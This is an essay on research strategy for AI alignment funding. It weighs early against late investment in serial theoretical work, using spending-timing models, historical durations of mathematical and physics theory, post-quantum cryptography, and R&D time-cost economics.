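The median guess was that people had already done three times as much work on AI-later. That gives a ratio of 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on AI-later is about one and a half times as valuable. He chose the two models to err in opposite directions and expects the true ratio to fall between their results.

The inputs were guesses by a few colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Eight of them estimated the probabilities after a discussion, and each of the other ratios had five estimates, made without discussion. Their answers varied widely. In the model without growth, using the lowest answer to every question gives a ratio of 0.12, and using the highest gives 153. The 0.22 also needs replacing if the models are used today, since many forecasters now think the near period is far more likely than these colleagues did. If the two periods were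 equally likely and nothing else changed, the ratios would be 15 and 3, and both models would favor near scenarios.

That supports early research, but not long theoretical programs. Logarithmic returns depend only on total resources, so in these models a thousand researchers in the last year are as good as fifty researchers for twenty years. The reason to work on near scenarios is that few others will, but a program with a D of 25 years can't help in any of them. For AI-soon, Cotton-Barratt suggests assuming a particular kind of AI and solving some cases rather than seeking a comprehensive answer, which is close to the opposite of rebuilding the concepts from the ground up.

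The logarithmic rule also shows how productive empirical work must be to match the theory program in the 4-in-10,000 example. Suppose empirical work helps in half of all futures and will receive $2 billion before the deadline. Another $40 million would add 2 percent. For that addition to match the theory program, doubling the resources for empirical work would have to raise the chance of success by 2.8 percentage points in the futures where it helps. If empirical work will receive $20 billion anyway, a doubling would have to add 28 points. Theory therefore becomes a better use of money as others spend more on experiments, whether or not the theory work is serial.

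Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares futures in which AI systems fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It concludes that, for preventing an AI takeover, experienced people who can start work immediately probably do most good by planning for the shorter timelines, while funders should probably plan for dates closer to 2035 because new projects need time before they can absorb large sums. It also estimates that a future without a takeover would be 30 to 50 percent more valuable on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one. It is a self-described rough note, and the two people who made its estimates say that they might have reached a different ranking on another day.

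If funders should aim at 2035, they should prefer theoretical work that can be finished in about nine years. Soares's 25-year pieces of research, if started now, would not be finished in time even in the 2045 scenario.

### A model of how fast to spend

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a more detailed model for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. Each year, a single funder divides money between research and influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. The chance of success is an S-shaped function of accumulated research and influence, so progress helps little at first, a lot in the middle, and little again after that. A computer searches for the spending schedule with the best overall chance of success, given a forecast of when AGI arrives.

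This model has a setting for serial research. Leaving out the gradual loss of old results, research grows according to

yearly growth in research = (yearly spending)^0.3 × (research so far)^α

When α is zero, the default, past research doesn't change how much new research a given budget buys. Cook and Corlouer call research "highly serial" when α is −0.5, which they think could describe a field that depends on a few problems only a few people can solve. Each doubling of past research then cuts what the budget buys by 29 percent. When α is +0.5, or "highly parallelizable", each doubling raises it by 41 percent. This can happen when earlier results break a problem into pieces that more people can work on.

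Both settings raised early spending compared with the default. The parallelizable result makes sense because early research makes later research cheaper, so it acts as an investment. Cook and Corlouer found the serial result more surprising and left it for later work. One possible explanation, which they didn't test, is that saving becomes less attractive. Their funder sometimes saves for a large push up the steep part of the S-curve later, and that push achieves less if research keeps getting more expensive.

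In any case, the result has little bearing on Soares's kind of serial work, because α makes faster research more expensive without setting a minimum duration. In the equation above, the funder can always halve the time, even for "highly serial" research, by spending about ten times as much per year, or five times as much in total. Cutting the time to a tenth costs about 215 times as much in total. That may be a realistic estimate of how inefficiently money buys time, but a rich enough funder can still get below any D. The order of spending doesn't matter in the equation either. A funder who spends a lot in the first year and little in the tenth ends up with the same research as one who does the reverse, which can't happen if each step has to wait for the one before.

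The main results are about difficulty and timing. The table gives the best average spending rate for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital per year, on research and influence together:

| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | Median AGI date 2040 | Median AGI date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Easy, medium and hard mean a 25, 10 or 4 percent chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022, with progress also counting for less in the harder cases. The optimal spending rates in all these cases are above the 3 percent or less that Cook and Corlouer estimated funders were spending. A harder problem raises the optimal rate if AGI is expected around 2030 but lowers it if AGI is expected later, probably because the funder then has time to build up enough money to reach the steep part of the S-curve. For a hard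 problem and a 2050 median, the best schedule is only 1.55 percent better than spending a steady 4 percent a year. This is the case most like the one for long theoretical work, and the timing of spending hardly matters to it in this model. Timing might well matter more in a model that included a real minimum duration for research.

In Cook and Corlouer's model, early spending is still worthwhile even if the funder expects a late warning. They added a "fire alarm", a period in which the funder knows that AGI is close. They guessed that doubling research spending in that period would speed up research by only about 3.5 percent, since few people would have the access and skill to contribute. A six-month alarm in which the funder can spend a tenth of the money still made success 36 percent more likely in relative terms, and it also raised the best rate of spending before the alarm.

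The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes on each of his guesses, though sometimes no longer than that. More than half of the wealth behind the model's starting budget belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt weeks after the model came out. In the model, a smaller starting budget lowers the share that should be spent early.

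### If hard worlds are also slow ones

The three-factor product includes a credence in hard alignment, so the probability of the interval must be estimated for worlds where alignment is hard. It is easy to estimate it from an average D by mistake, but D may be longest in those worlds. If theory takes 40 years there, an early start will probably fail too.

In the constant-chance example with a median deadline 10 years away and a delay of 10 years, the deadline has an 18 percent chance of falling in the interval for a 15-year program and a 3 percent chance for a 40-year one. Suppose 2 of the 5 percentage points of credence are on worlds where theory takes 15 years and the other 3 on worlds where it takes 40. The gain is still about 4.5 in 10,000, but almost four fifths of it comes from the 15-year worlds, so the 40-year worlds, which worry people most, add little to the case for starting now.

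This doesn't always count against an early start. If the deadline were almost certain to fall 20 to 30 years from now, a 5-year program could wait ten years but a 20-year program couldn't, so a longer D would make starting now more important. The objection applies once D is longer than the likely T, and D doesn't have to be very long for that if deadlines are as short as many people now expect. Difficulty and duration also may not go together. A problem can be hard because it needs an idea that hardly anyone would think of, but quick to finish once somebody has it.

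If they do go together, a funder should choose theoretical problems partly by how soon people could finish them. *Saturating the Difficulty Levels of Alignment* proposes spreading researchers over approaches that would fail at different levels of difficulty, according to how likely each level is. It warns that assigning people to the worst case can be worse than having them work on an easier one. Limited time is another reason to put less weight on the worst case, because a plan that would work at any difficulty is little use if nobody can complete it.

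### What unfinished theory could be good for

Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that a theory can be useful even if it isn't finished by the deadline, whereas the discussion so far has treated such a theory as worthless. He says that even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda could guide the work of future AI systems, and that without one people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about which directions matter. He considers it worthwhile to make as much partial progress as possible before AI takes off, particularly on agent foundations and decision theory, even if human researchers would need decades to make them practical.

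If Nesov is right, the early start also has value when T < D. Let u be the value of the extra progress it brings, as a share of the value of a finished theory. The last factor in the product then becomes

probability that D ≤ T < D + d, plus u × probability that T < D

For a 25-year program and a median deadline 10 years away, the deadline has a 9 percent chance of falling in the interval and an 82 percent chance of coming before the program finishes. Counting unfinished theory as worth a tenth as much as finished theory nearly doubles the gain from starting early. Counting it as worth half as much makes the gain more than five times as large, and most of the case for starting early then no longer depends on finishing.

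People who replied to Nesov on LessWrong raised several conditions that u depends on. One is that AI systems take up the research at all. Nikola Jurkovic thinks they probably won't if the leaders of AI companies don't respect it, and that current researchers should therefore put much of their effort into making their work credible. John Wentworth, who works on such theory, disagrees, arguing that outsiders can direct publicly available models at whatever problems they like. Others answered that the companies control most of the computing power and may stop offering their best models to the public.

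The AI doing the research must also be trustworthy, which is difficult to ensure if alignment is hard. If people can't tell whether the AI is trying to help, they can't safely accept its theory of alignment unless they can check it themselves. Proofs are relatively easy to check, but it's much harder to check that the definitions capture what people care about. Early work may be most useful if it settles those definitions.

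Finally, the unfinished work has to point in the right direction, so the reply still faces the problem of nearsightedness. Another commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, warned that flawed agendas could entrench bad ideas in the AI's research, in which case u would be negative. He estimated from intuition that short timelines probably reduce usefulness by a factor of ten.

Nesov's reply also challenges the serial argument. If AI systems can finish in months a chain of work that would take people decades, D was much shorter than it looked, and a funder could perhaps have left the whole chain to them. If they can't, a chain that people leave half finished will stay unfinished. A human head start matters most between these two cases, when AI systems can continue a line of research but can't be relied on to choose the right one.

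## How long theory has taken in mathematics, physics and cryptography

The value of an early start depends heavily on D, and nobody can measure D for alignment theory before the theory exists. The best substitute is probably how long theoretical work has taken in older fields.

### How long conjectures stay open

The largest collections of data cover mathematical conjectures, which are statements proposed as true but not yet proved. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) describes a collection that the research group AI Impacts made from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated in 2020. The group recorded when each conjecture was posed and when, if ever, it was settled. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the results closely. About half of these conjectures are therefore still open 117 years after they are posed, and an old open conjecture is no more likely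 to be settled in the next year than a new one.

*On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) also used Wikipedia, which gave usable dates for 144 conjectures, 60 of them settled. The data were compatible with a rate of 1 percent a year, which means an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of about 69. At that rate, a conjecture has a 14 percent chance of being settled within 15 years and a 22 percent chance within 25. With Bergal's half-life, the chances are 9 and 14 percent.

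Those odds look poor for a funder with 15 years left, but they may be too low, because conjectures that people settle quickly rarely become famous enough to list. Hisano and Sornette found signs of this in their data. The number of new conjectures has grown by about 2 percent a year, so a complete list would contain many young ones, and theirs had too few. They suspect that it leaves out many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades, the range a funder needs to know about. On the other hand, Bergal points out that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone has solved it, which would make the waits look too short.

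The number of mathematicians grew throughout the period, so the data might have shown whether extra people settle conjectures sooner. But Hisano and Sornette concluded that they had too few cases, and too many things changing at once, to find the underlying pattern. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported in August that AI systems are solving some of Paul Erdős's open problems, so past rates may not hold much longer.

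Forecasts based on these rates also need care. Hisano and Sornette gave a 41 percent chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024, slightly less than the 50 percent that *New Scientist* had published on the basis of 18 solved problems. Nobody settled it by then. The 41 percent seems to be the chance of a solution at some point in the 53 years from 1971, when the question was new, to 2024. For a question still open in 2012, a rate of 1 percent a year gives only about an 11 percent chance of a solution over the next 12 years.

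A bigger problem is that a conjecture's age doesn't show how long anyone worked on it. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists the dates of some well-known cases. The Adams conjecture took 8 years, the Heawood conjecture 78, and William Burnside's conjecture about finite groups 60, from 1902 to 1962. But the connected steps that led to the proof of Burnside's conjecture took only about six years. Michio Suzuki proved a special case in 1957, Walter Feit, Marshall Hall and John Thompson proved a broader one in 1960, and Feit and Thompson's full 255-page proof appeared in 1963. No team worked on the problem for 60 years, though some of the earlier wait may have been unavoidable, because the proof used methods that other people had developed in the meantime.

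### General relativity

Soares's picture of a researcher who withdraws for years to rework the concepts comes partly from general relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity. Einstein started in 1907, when he realized that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight. By 1912 he had concluded that gravity is the curving of space and time near heavy objects. He then needed equations for how matter produces the curvature. These steps had to come in roughly this order, since nobody would look for such equations before suspecting that gravity was curvature.

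In the winter of 1912 to 1913, Einstein considered equations for gravity that were very close to the right ones, but rejected them, partly because he wrongly thought they disagreed with Newton's law where gravity is weak. In 1913 he published different equations with the geometer Marcel Grossmann. He and his friend Michele Besso calculated that these implied a drift in Mercury's orbit of 18 arcseconds per century, while astronomers had measured about 43. Einstein kept the equations for another two years anyway, then gave them up in the autumn of 1915 and presented the right ones on 25 November.

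Einstein took eight years to develop general relativity, but he published almost nothing on gravity between 1907 and 1911, when he was working mainly on quantum theory. The sustained work took a little over four years, and he spent about half of that on the wrong equations. A colleague who found the mistake in 1913 could have saved him two years, so help from others could have shortened even this famous example of serial work. His 1913 theory was also a subtly wrong framing of the kind that worries Soares, but Einstein abandoned it himself at 36, so correcting it did not require a new generation of physicists.

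Einstein built general relativity on existing geometry. Bernhard Riemann had introduced curved spaces with any number of dimensions in a lecture in 1854, and Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had published a full set of methods for calculating with them by about 1900. Grossmann, a former classmate, led Einstein to this work in 1912. General relativity took 61 years, counted from Riemann's lecture. If the geometry hadn't existed in 1912, developing it might have taken many years even with an unlimited budget.

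That is a good argument for having a large stock of theory, but a weaker one for funding alignment theory in particular. Ricci and Levi-Civita weren't trying to explain gravity, and someone who wanted a better theory of gravity in 1854 would have had little reason to fund research in geometry.

### Grothendieck's seminar

Alexander Grothendieck's work fits the picture of solitary research less well. Algebraic geometry studies the shapes that polynomial equations describe. In 1949 André Weil conjectured patterns in the number of solutions that such equations have in finite number systems. Mathematicians came to see that a proof might need something like topology, the study of shape, for systems in which the usual topology made no sense. Jean-Pierre Serre took an important step toward this in 1955. Grothendieck, who had moved into algebraic geometry from another field at about that time, announced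 in 1958 a program for rebuilding the whole subject.

He then carried it out with many other people. From 1960 to 1969 he ran a seminar near Paris in which participants such as Michael Artin, Jean-Louis Verdier and Pierre Deligne worked out parts of the theory and wrote them up. Jean Dieudonné, an established mathematician, helped him write the foundations, which came out in eight installments between 1960 and 1967 and covered only four of the thirteen planned chapters. Grothendieck did not retreat to a village in the Pyrenees until 1991, two decades after leaving the institute where he held the seminar.

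Bernard Dwork proved one of Weil's conjectures in 1960 by a different route, Grothendieck and his colleagues proved more of them with the new theory, and Deligne proved the last in 1973. By Kang and colleagues' dates, this took 24 years, nearly the same as the long pieces in Soares's toy model. The chain of ideas from Weil to Serre to Grothendieck to Deligne seems hard to rearrange. It also needed a younger generation, since Deligne was a small child in 1949. But Deligne used his teacher Grothendieck's framing rather than overturning it, and found a way around some further conjectures that Grothendieck had expected the proof to need.

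Grothendieck made the change of direction largely alone, over about three years, from roughly 1955 to 1958. After he set out the program, many people could work on it at the same time. A funder who supported only lone theorists would miss most of what made the 1960s so productive.

### A theorem with about a hundred authors

Mathematicians have sometimes divided theoretical work on a far larger scale. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are of whole numbers. The classification theorem shows that every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. About 100 authors contributed to the proof, which runs to tens of thousands of pages in several hundred articles.

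Solomon's *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups* traces the question of how to classify these groups to the 1890s, but sustained work began in 1954, when Richard Brauer argued for a particular approach. Feit and Thompson's 1963 proof was the first major sign that this approach could work. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein set out a 16-step plan for the whole proof, and Aschbacher's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* dates its completion to the summer of 1980.

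The field took 18 years to get from Brauer's idea to a full plan for classifying the finite simple groups, and 8 years to carry it out. This looks somewhat like a serial part followed by a parallelizable one, though people also proved essential results before 1972, and the list of known groups kept changing. Solomon (1995), in *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification*, counts 21 new sporadic groups between 1965 and 1974.

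The strategy divided simple groups into four types, according to whether they were small or large and, in a technical sense, odd or even. Mathematicians could work on different types at the same time because the proof is by induction. They imagined the smallest simple group missing from the list, so they could assume that the list covered every smaller one without waiting for the other cases to be proved. A well-chosen assumption can let many people share work that looks sequential, but someone must know the subject well enough to choose it.

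When the project ended is less clear. Aschbacher noted at the time that at least a thousand pages of the proof hadn't appeared in print. Most of the gaps found later were easy to fix, but one wasn't, and he and Stephen Smith closed it in 2004 with two books of about 1,300 pages in total. The project therefore took either 26 or 50 years, depending on which end date is used. In an article excerpted in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Aschbacher writes that group theorists had used the theorem since about 1980, and that virtually none of the field's major problems from before then remained open. Relying on an incomplete proof for 24 years did them little harm, but doing so would be much riskier for someone deciding whether to trust a powerful AI system.

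Work can also be slow simply because few people do it. In 1981 Gorenstein and Richard Lyons began to rewrite the whole proof in one place. They and a few colleagues planned twelve volumes, and in 2018 Solomon hoped to finish by 2023. Texas State University's *Highlights from the Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* (2023) reports that eight had appeared by March 2023. Rewriting a known proof doesn't have to take four decades, since the team had already assigned separate parts to separate people and could presumably have divided the work among more of them.

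### Prime gaps and the Polymath project

Extra people helped much faster in a project on prime numbers. The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. In May 2013 Yitang Zhang, who had published little in the area for more than a decade, proved that infinitely many pairs differ by at most 70,000,000. His was the first proof for any fixed number that didn't rely on an unproved assumption. Zhang left lowering that number to others, and mathematicians soon formed an online project to do it.

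Polymath (2014), in *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project*, collects recollections from the participants, who also published results under that joint name. The bound fell as follows, with the figure for February 2014 coming from Green (2014), in *Bounded gaps between primes*:

| Date | Largest gap needed | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | 70,000,000 | Yitang Zhang |
| End of June 2013 | under 7,000 | online project |
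| Summer 2013 | 4,680 | online project |
| Late 2013 | 600 | James Maynard |
| February 2014 | 252 | online project, with Maynard |
| Spring 2014 | 246 | online project, with Maynard |

A dozen or two active participants made the improvements, with many more people following along. By June they had split into five groups, which Terence Tao, one of the organizers, compares to a production line. One group would improve an estimate and pass it to the next, and the last would turn it into a new bound, often on the same day. The first version of the paper was 163 pages long, and nobody had needed to keep all of it in mind during the research.

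But the group started from Zhang's proof, and the biggest improvement after that came from Maynard, who had just finished his doctorate and was staying away from the project to avoid competing with it. He returned to ideas he'd had several months earlier and found a simpler argument that didn't need the hardest part of Zhang's work. Tao reached similar conclusions independently, so Maynard wasn't the only person who could have taken this step, but the project hadn't found it by dividing up Zhang's proof. The group then lowered Maynard's bound from 600 to 246 in about eight months. Such methods can't get below 6 even with a strong unproved assumption, so no number of participants could reach 2 without a new idea.

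Maynard credits the project's success partly to its clear goals and to a problem that could be divided into modules. The first Polymath project found a new proof of an important theorem in six weeks with the help of dozens of people, but several later ones stalled, even though they began with similar levels of participation. Tao (2025) describes a more recent kind of collaboration, in which people translate proofs into a form that computers can check. Someone first writes a blueprint that breaks the theorem into small pieces, and anyone can then work on a piece. This works well when a proof already exists.

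Tao also mentions a drawback. He shelved a research project that he expected to take months or years, because he could improve the prime gap record with ten minutes of effort. If a sudden increase in funding creates many quick, measurable tasks, it might draw people away from the slow work that the serial argument is about.

### Cryptography before the quantum computer

Post-quantum cryptography is the closest of these histories to alignment theory, because people worked on the problem before anyone knew whether or when it would become urgent. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer, which nobody had yet built, could quickly factor large numbers and compute discrete logarithms. That would break the public-key encryption that secures most internet traffic.

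Much of the theory behind the replacements concerns lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai proved that random examples of one lattice problem are at least as hard as the hardest examples of related ones. This matters because encryption has to use random examples. Oded Regev introduced a more convenient problem, learning with errors, in 2005, and he and two colleagues published a more efficient version in 2010. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for complete systems. It accepted 69 into the first round, and in August 2024 it published its first three standards, two of them based on lattices. The standards came 30 years after Shor's algorithm, and the competition took 8 of those years.

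Foresight explains only part of this. As with Riemann's geometry, useful theory was available partly because people had built it for other reasons. Ajtai was mainly interested in what makes problems hard on average, and in 1978, sixteen years before Shor's result, Robert McEliece published a system that still seems safe against quantum computers. Cryptographers could also publish this work and build careers on it whether or not anyone ever built a quantum computer. Alignment theorists need a similar reason to work on a problem if a funder expects them to spend decades on it without knowing whether anyone will need the results.

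Inventing a new system also isn't enough, because people have to install it. Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* warns that when the foundations of a cryptographic system break, there is no quick fix unless a replacement is ready. Michele Mosca, who discusses the problem in a 2015 paper, *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, proposed a simple test for when to worry, which CryptoExperts (2016) present in their slides. Let x be the number of years for which information must stay secret, y the years needed to switch to new systems, and z the years until a quantum computer can break the old ones. There is a problem if

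x + y > z

Suppose data must stay secret for 10 years (x), switching to new encryption takes 10 years (y), and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 15 years (z). Data encrypted the old way in year 10 must stay secret until year 20, but an attacker who has stored it can read it from year 15. Everything encrypted the old way between years 5 and 10 becomes readable too soon, even though the switch finishes five years before the quantum computer arrives. If y alone is greater than z, the old systems are still in use when the quantum computer arrives.

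The inequality doesn't include the time needed to invent the new systems, which for alignment theory is D. Nothing in alignment obviously corresponds to x, but y corresponds to A, the number of years AI developers need to put a finished theory into practice. The theory arrives in time only if D + A ≤ T. A 15-year program followed by three years of adoption needs 18 years, so adoption makes the latest safe starting date three years earlier.

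### How long scrutiny takes

The NIST competition also showed how long a mistake can go unnoticed. One candidate, SIKE, used a 2011 design based on maps between elliptic curves. In July 2022 NIST moved it into a fourth round of review. Less than a month later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key for the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core. Earlier that year, Ward Beullens had broken the smallest version of another candidate, the 17-year-old scheme Rainbow, in a weekend on a laptop.

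Castryck and Decru's attack relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, long before SIKE. So most of the 11 years seems to have been a wait for somebody to make the connection, which doesn't show that good scrutiny takes at least a decade. More people with the right background might have made the connection sooner. Microsoft had offered $50,000 for breaking a reduced version, which isn't a lot of money for a problem that few people understood. Late money should be able to shorten this kind of wait.

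Scrutiny could be harder to obtain for alignment theory than for cryptography. A cryptographer who recovers the secret key has proved that the system is broken. If a theory of alignment relies on a bad definition of a goal, there might be no comparable proof of the flaw until someone builds a system based on the theory.

### Durations without a deadline or a budget

All these cases are weak evidence about D, partly because none is very close to alignment. AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) reports on a search for people who had worked on a severe and complex problem decades in advance, without much feedback, wide scientific concern or experience of similar problems. The search covered 20 leads and found no clear example, though quantum-safe cryptography was among six that seemed worth a closer look. One researcher spent only about half an hour on each, so better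 examples may exist. Still, even people who seemed to be preparing without feedback usually had some. Einstein could check his theory against Mercury's orbit, and the cryptographers could test their schemes by trying to break them.

People also choose these cases already knowing which theories succeeded. Einstein spent much of his last thirty years looking for a theory that would unite gravity with electromagnetism, working in much the same way as before, and never found one. Any average that includes general relativity but leaves out the search for a unified theory will make deep theoretical work look faster and more reliable than it is.

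The lack of a deadline probably has the opposite effect. Most of these researchers could take as long as they liked, and some of them worked on other things for years. In November 1915, when Einstein knew that David Hilbert was looking for the same equations, he presented four papers in four weeks. It is unknown how much sooner he would have finished if he'd had a rival since 1911.

Few theoretical fields have had large sums to spend on going faster, either. The four years it took to develop general relativity and the 26 or 50 years it took to classify the finite simple groups are therefore upper limits on D for those projects, and D may be much lower. Prizes are the closest pure mathematics has come to testing whether money speeds up research. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven famous problems, and mathematicians solved one of them in the next 25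 years. But a prize pays for success rather than for staff, and Grigori Perelman, who solved that problem, had started work on it before the offer and turned the money down.

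## How far money has shortened research and development

Software companies, weapons makers and drug firms often have the deadlines and budgets that pure mathematicians lack. Their projects are better evidence of how much adding money late can shorten a project, though mostly for work whose steps people could list in advance.

### Adding people to a late project

Frederick Brooks managed the development of a large IBM operating system in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he wrote that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", which became known as Brooks's law. He called this an outrageous oversimplification, and the effect of adding people depends on the task. People can reap wheat entirely in parallel because they don't have to talk to each other, while Brooks thought that much debugging was serial. Other tasks fall in between, because people can divide them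 but then have to coordinate. If everyone must coordinate with everyone else, n workers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four people have six times as many pairs as two.

Brooks gives the example of a 12-person-month job that three people are supposed to finish in four months. The first quarter of the work takes them two months instead of one. Nine person-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, which leaves two doing the planned work. Five trained people then have seven person-months of work to do in one month. They must also divide the job up again, which wastes some finished work, and test the product for longer. Brooks concludes that the product will be just as late as if nobody had joined.

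Whether the newcomers help depends on how much work the redivision and extra testing add. The original three would have finished after five months in total. Five people with seven person-months of work left would finish after 4.4 months, so the newcomers still help unless those two costs add another three person-months. Brooks doesn't measure either cost. His example also leaves so little time that a month of training uses up half of it.

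If a new theorist needs three years to become useful, hiring one 15 years before the deadline will probably help, while hiring one four years before it may take more of experienced people's time than it saves. Brooks's law is therefore a reason to have trained people ready before an emergency. Training them early costs less than having the theory ready, and a funder could do it without believing that the theory must take a long time to develop.

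Evidence on team size is mixed, and little of it concerns late projects. In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) studied 201 open-source software projects with more than 100,000 developers. Output per developer, on measures such as the number of changes submitted, fell as teams grew. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) repeated the central analyses with four data-extraction tools and also found a decline with each one. But *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes a study by other researchers in which output grew faster than team size in projects with fewer than 20 contributors, although this advantage began to shrink beyond 10 people.

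Even the negative results don't establish Brooks's law, because a team's total output can rise while output per person falls. If each of ten developers produces 60 percent of what they would alone, the team still produces six times as much as one person.

### What each percent of time saved costs

Economists measure the trade-off between time and cost as an elasticity, the percentage by which total cost rises when a project takes 1 percent less time. Halving the time doubles the cost if the elasticity is 1 and quadruples it if the elasticity is 2.

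Scherer's 1966 study has no sample of projects, but his formula for parallel research implies elasticities. Suppose a sponsor plans 60 approaches, each with a 5 percent chance of working, which together give about a 95 percent chance of success. Each costs $1,000 and takes one period. Spreading them out saves money because an early success makes the rest unnecessary:

| Periods over which the sponsor spreads the 60 approaches | Expected cost |
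|---|---|
| 12 | $21,100 |
| 6 | $23,800 |
| 3 | $29,700 |
| 2 | $36,400 |
| 1 | $60,000 |

Cutting the schedule from 12 periods to 6 adds 13 percent to the cost, while cutting it from 2 to 1 adds 65 percent, so the elasticity rises from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Spending more cannot cut the time below one period, because Scherer assumes that each approach takes at least that long.

Development can sometimes be sped up at no extra cost. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) returns to Nelson's example of a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and has a 40 percent chance of revealing a good design. Finishing the aircraft then costs another $50 million and takes 20 months with a good design, or $100 million and 50 months without one. The expected total is $90 million and 58 months with one prototype. It falls to $88 million and 50.8 months with two built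 at once, because the sponsor is less likely to end up with a bad design. By the same arithmetic, ten prototypes would bring the expected total to about $150 million and 40.2 months, and no number of prototypes could bring the time below 40 months.

Measuring the trade-off in real projects is much harder, because a firm normally carries out a project only once, at one speed. In *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*, Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) analyzed 29 product innovations to examine what determines the elasticity and how far firms overlapped the stages of a project. They also compared actual durations with the durations that would have been most profitable, assuming that managers had estimated costs and profits correctly, even for schedules their firms hadn't followed.

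Teece (1977), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, estimated how much finishing sooner raised the cost of 20 projects that set up factories abroad with US technology. Shortening a project raised its cost by a larger percentage when nobody had commercialized the technology before. Theoretical alignment work is even less like anything people have done before, which suggests that hurrying it would be expensive, although building a factory is very different from finding a definition.

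Many firms appear to work more slowly than would be cheapest. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018), in *Time compression (dis)economies*, estimated the trade-off between time and cost for 459 oil and gas projects from 1997 to 2010. About 88 percent would have cost less if the firms had gone faster, with an average saving of $6.3 million for finishing a month sooner. Overheads are a likely reason, since a firm keeps paying for staff and equipment until the project ends. Freeing theorists from other duties may be a similarly cheap way to save time, so a funder could shorten the research by a few years at little cost, even if shortening it much further is unaffordable.

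### Learning that people can't hurry

In 1989 the business strategy researchers Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool introduced the term "time compression diseconomies" for the extra cost of building up an asset, such as a skill or a reputation, in less time. A two-year degree taught in one year will probably leave students knowing less, even with twice as many teachers. In *Diseconomies of Time Compression*, Costa, Cool and Dierickx (2018) attribute much of the cost to the way resources build up over time, including limits on how much an organization can absorb, and illustrate these effects with a simulation.

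Later results vary by type of work. Only about 12 percent of the oil and gas projects had this problem, but Srikanth, Anand and Stan found it in UK fertility clinics (*The origins of time compression diseconomies*, 2021). The clinics that gained experience fastest improved their success rates less as that experience grew. The effect was larger where most cases were complex, and smaller where the clinic employed someone to coordinate its specialists.

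Theoretical work is probably more like the clinics than the oil fields, because researchers have to understand one result before they can tell what to do next. The comparison is loose, since the clinics were improving a known treatment and could see after each attempt whether it had worked. It still suggests that a funder who starts late should pay for coordinators as well as theorists.

### Researchers who repeat one another's work

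The economist Charles Jones represented duplication of research in a 1995 growth model with λ, the exponent on the number of researchers R in the growth equation discussed earlier. A lower λ means that more of the added researchers' effort goes into work someone else is already doing.

Suppose a program would take 15 years with its present staff, and ignore the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. Doubling the staff then has these effects:

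| | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | 1.68 times | 1.23 times |
| Time to finish | 8.9 years | 12.2 years |
| Total cost | 1.19 times | 1.62 times |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the higher value, and the lower one matches the exponent on research spending in Cook and Corlouer's model. Both are assumptions rather than measurements of theoretical research.

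This parameter, λ, is another way to express the time-cost elasticity. If speed is proportional to R^λ, finishing in half the time takes 2^(1/λ) times as many people for half as long. The elasticity is therefore 1/λ − 1, which is 0.33 for a λ of 0.75 and 2.33 for a λ of 0.3. Neither measure includes a minimum duration or the ceiling on useful research effort that Trammell proposes, so both will overestimate how much very large teams can speed up research.

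Economists can learn little about λ from steady growth. If the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year and technology by 2 percent, the growth equation fits any λ as long as β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is twice λ. A λ of 0.75 with a β of 1.5 fits as well as a λ of 0.3 with a β of 0.6. To tell these pairs apart, economists need cases in which research effort changed suddenly.

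### The Manhattan Project

The US Army took over atomic bomb development in the summer of 1942, and the project tested a bomb in July 1945. Much of the money went on developing several methods at once, so that the project didn't have to wait to learn which was best. Scherer reports that the authorities backed five ways of producing material for a bomb, at an expected cost of about $100 million each, and carried four of them into production. This was sensible, because the ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuges were among the favorites in December 1941, but the authorities canceled the centrifuge plant less than a year later.

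Money also sped up some theoretical work. In the summer of 1944, scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory concluded that plutonium made in reactors would not work in the gun-type bomb they had planned. They turned most of the laboratory to implosion, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides, and had a working design within a year. The design required difficult calculations about shock waves as well as engineering. But the physicists already knew the basic equations and could test their ideas with real explosives. A small group had also been working on implosion since 1943, so the laboratory could expand that work when its main plan failed.

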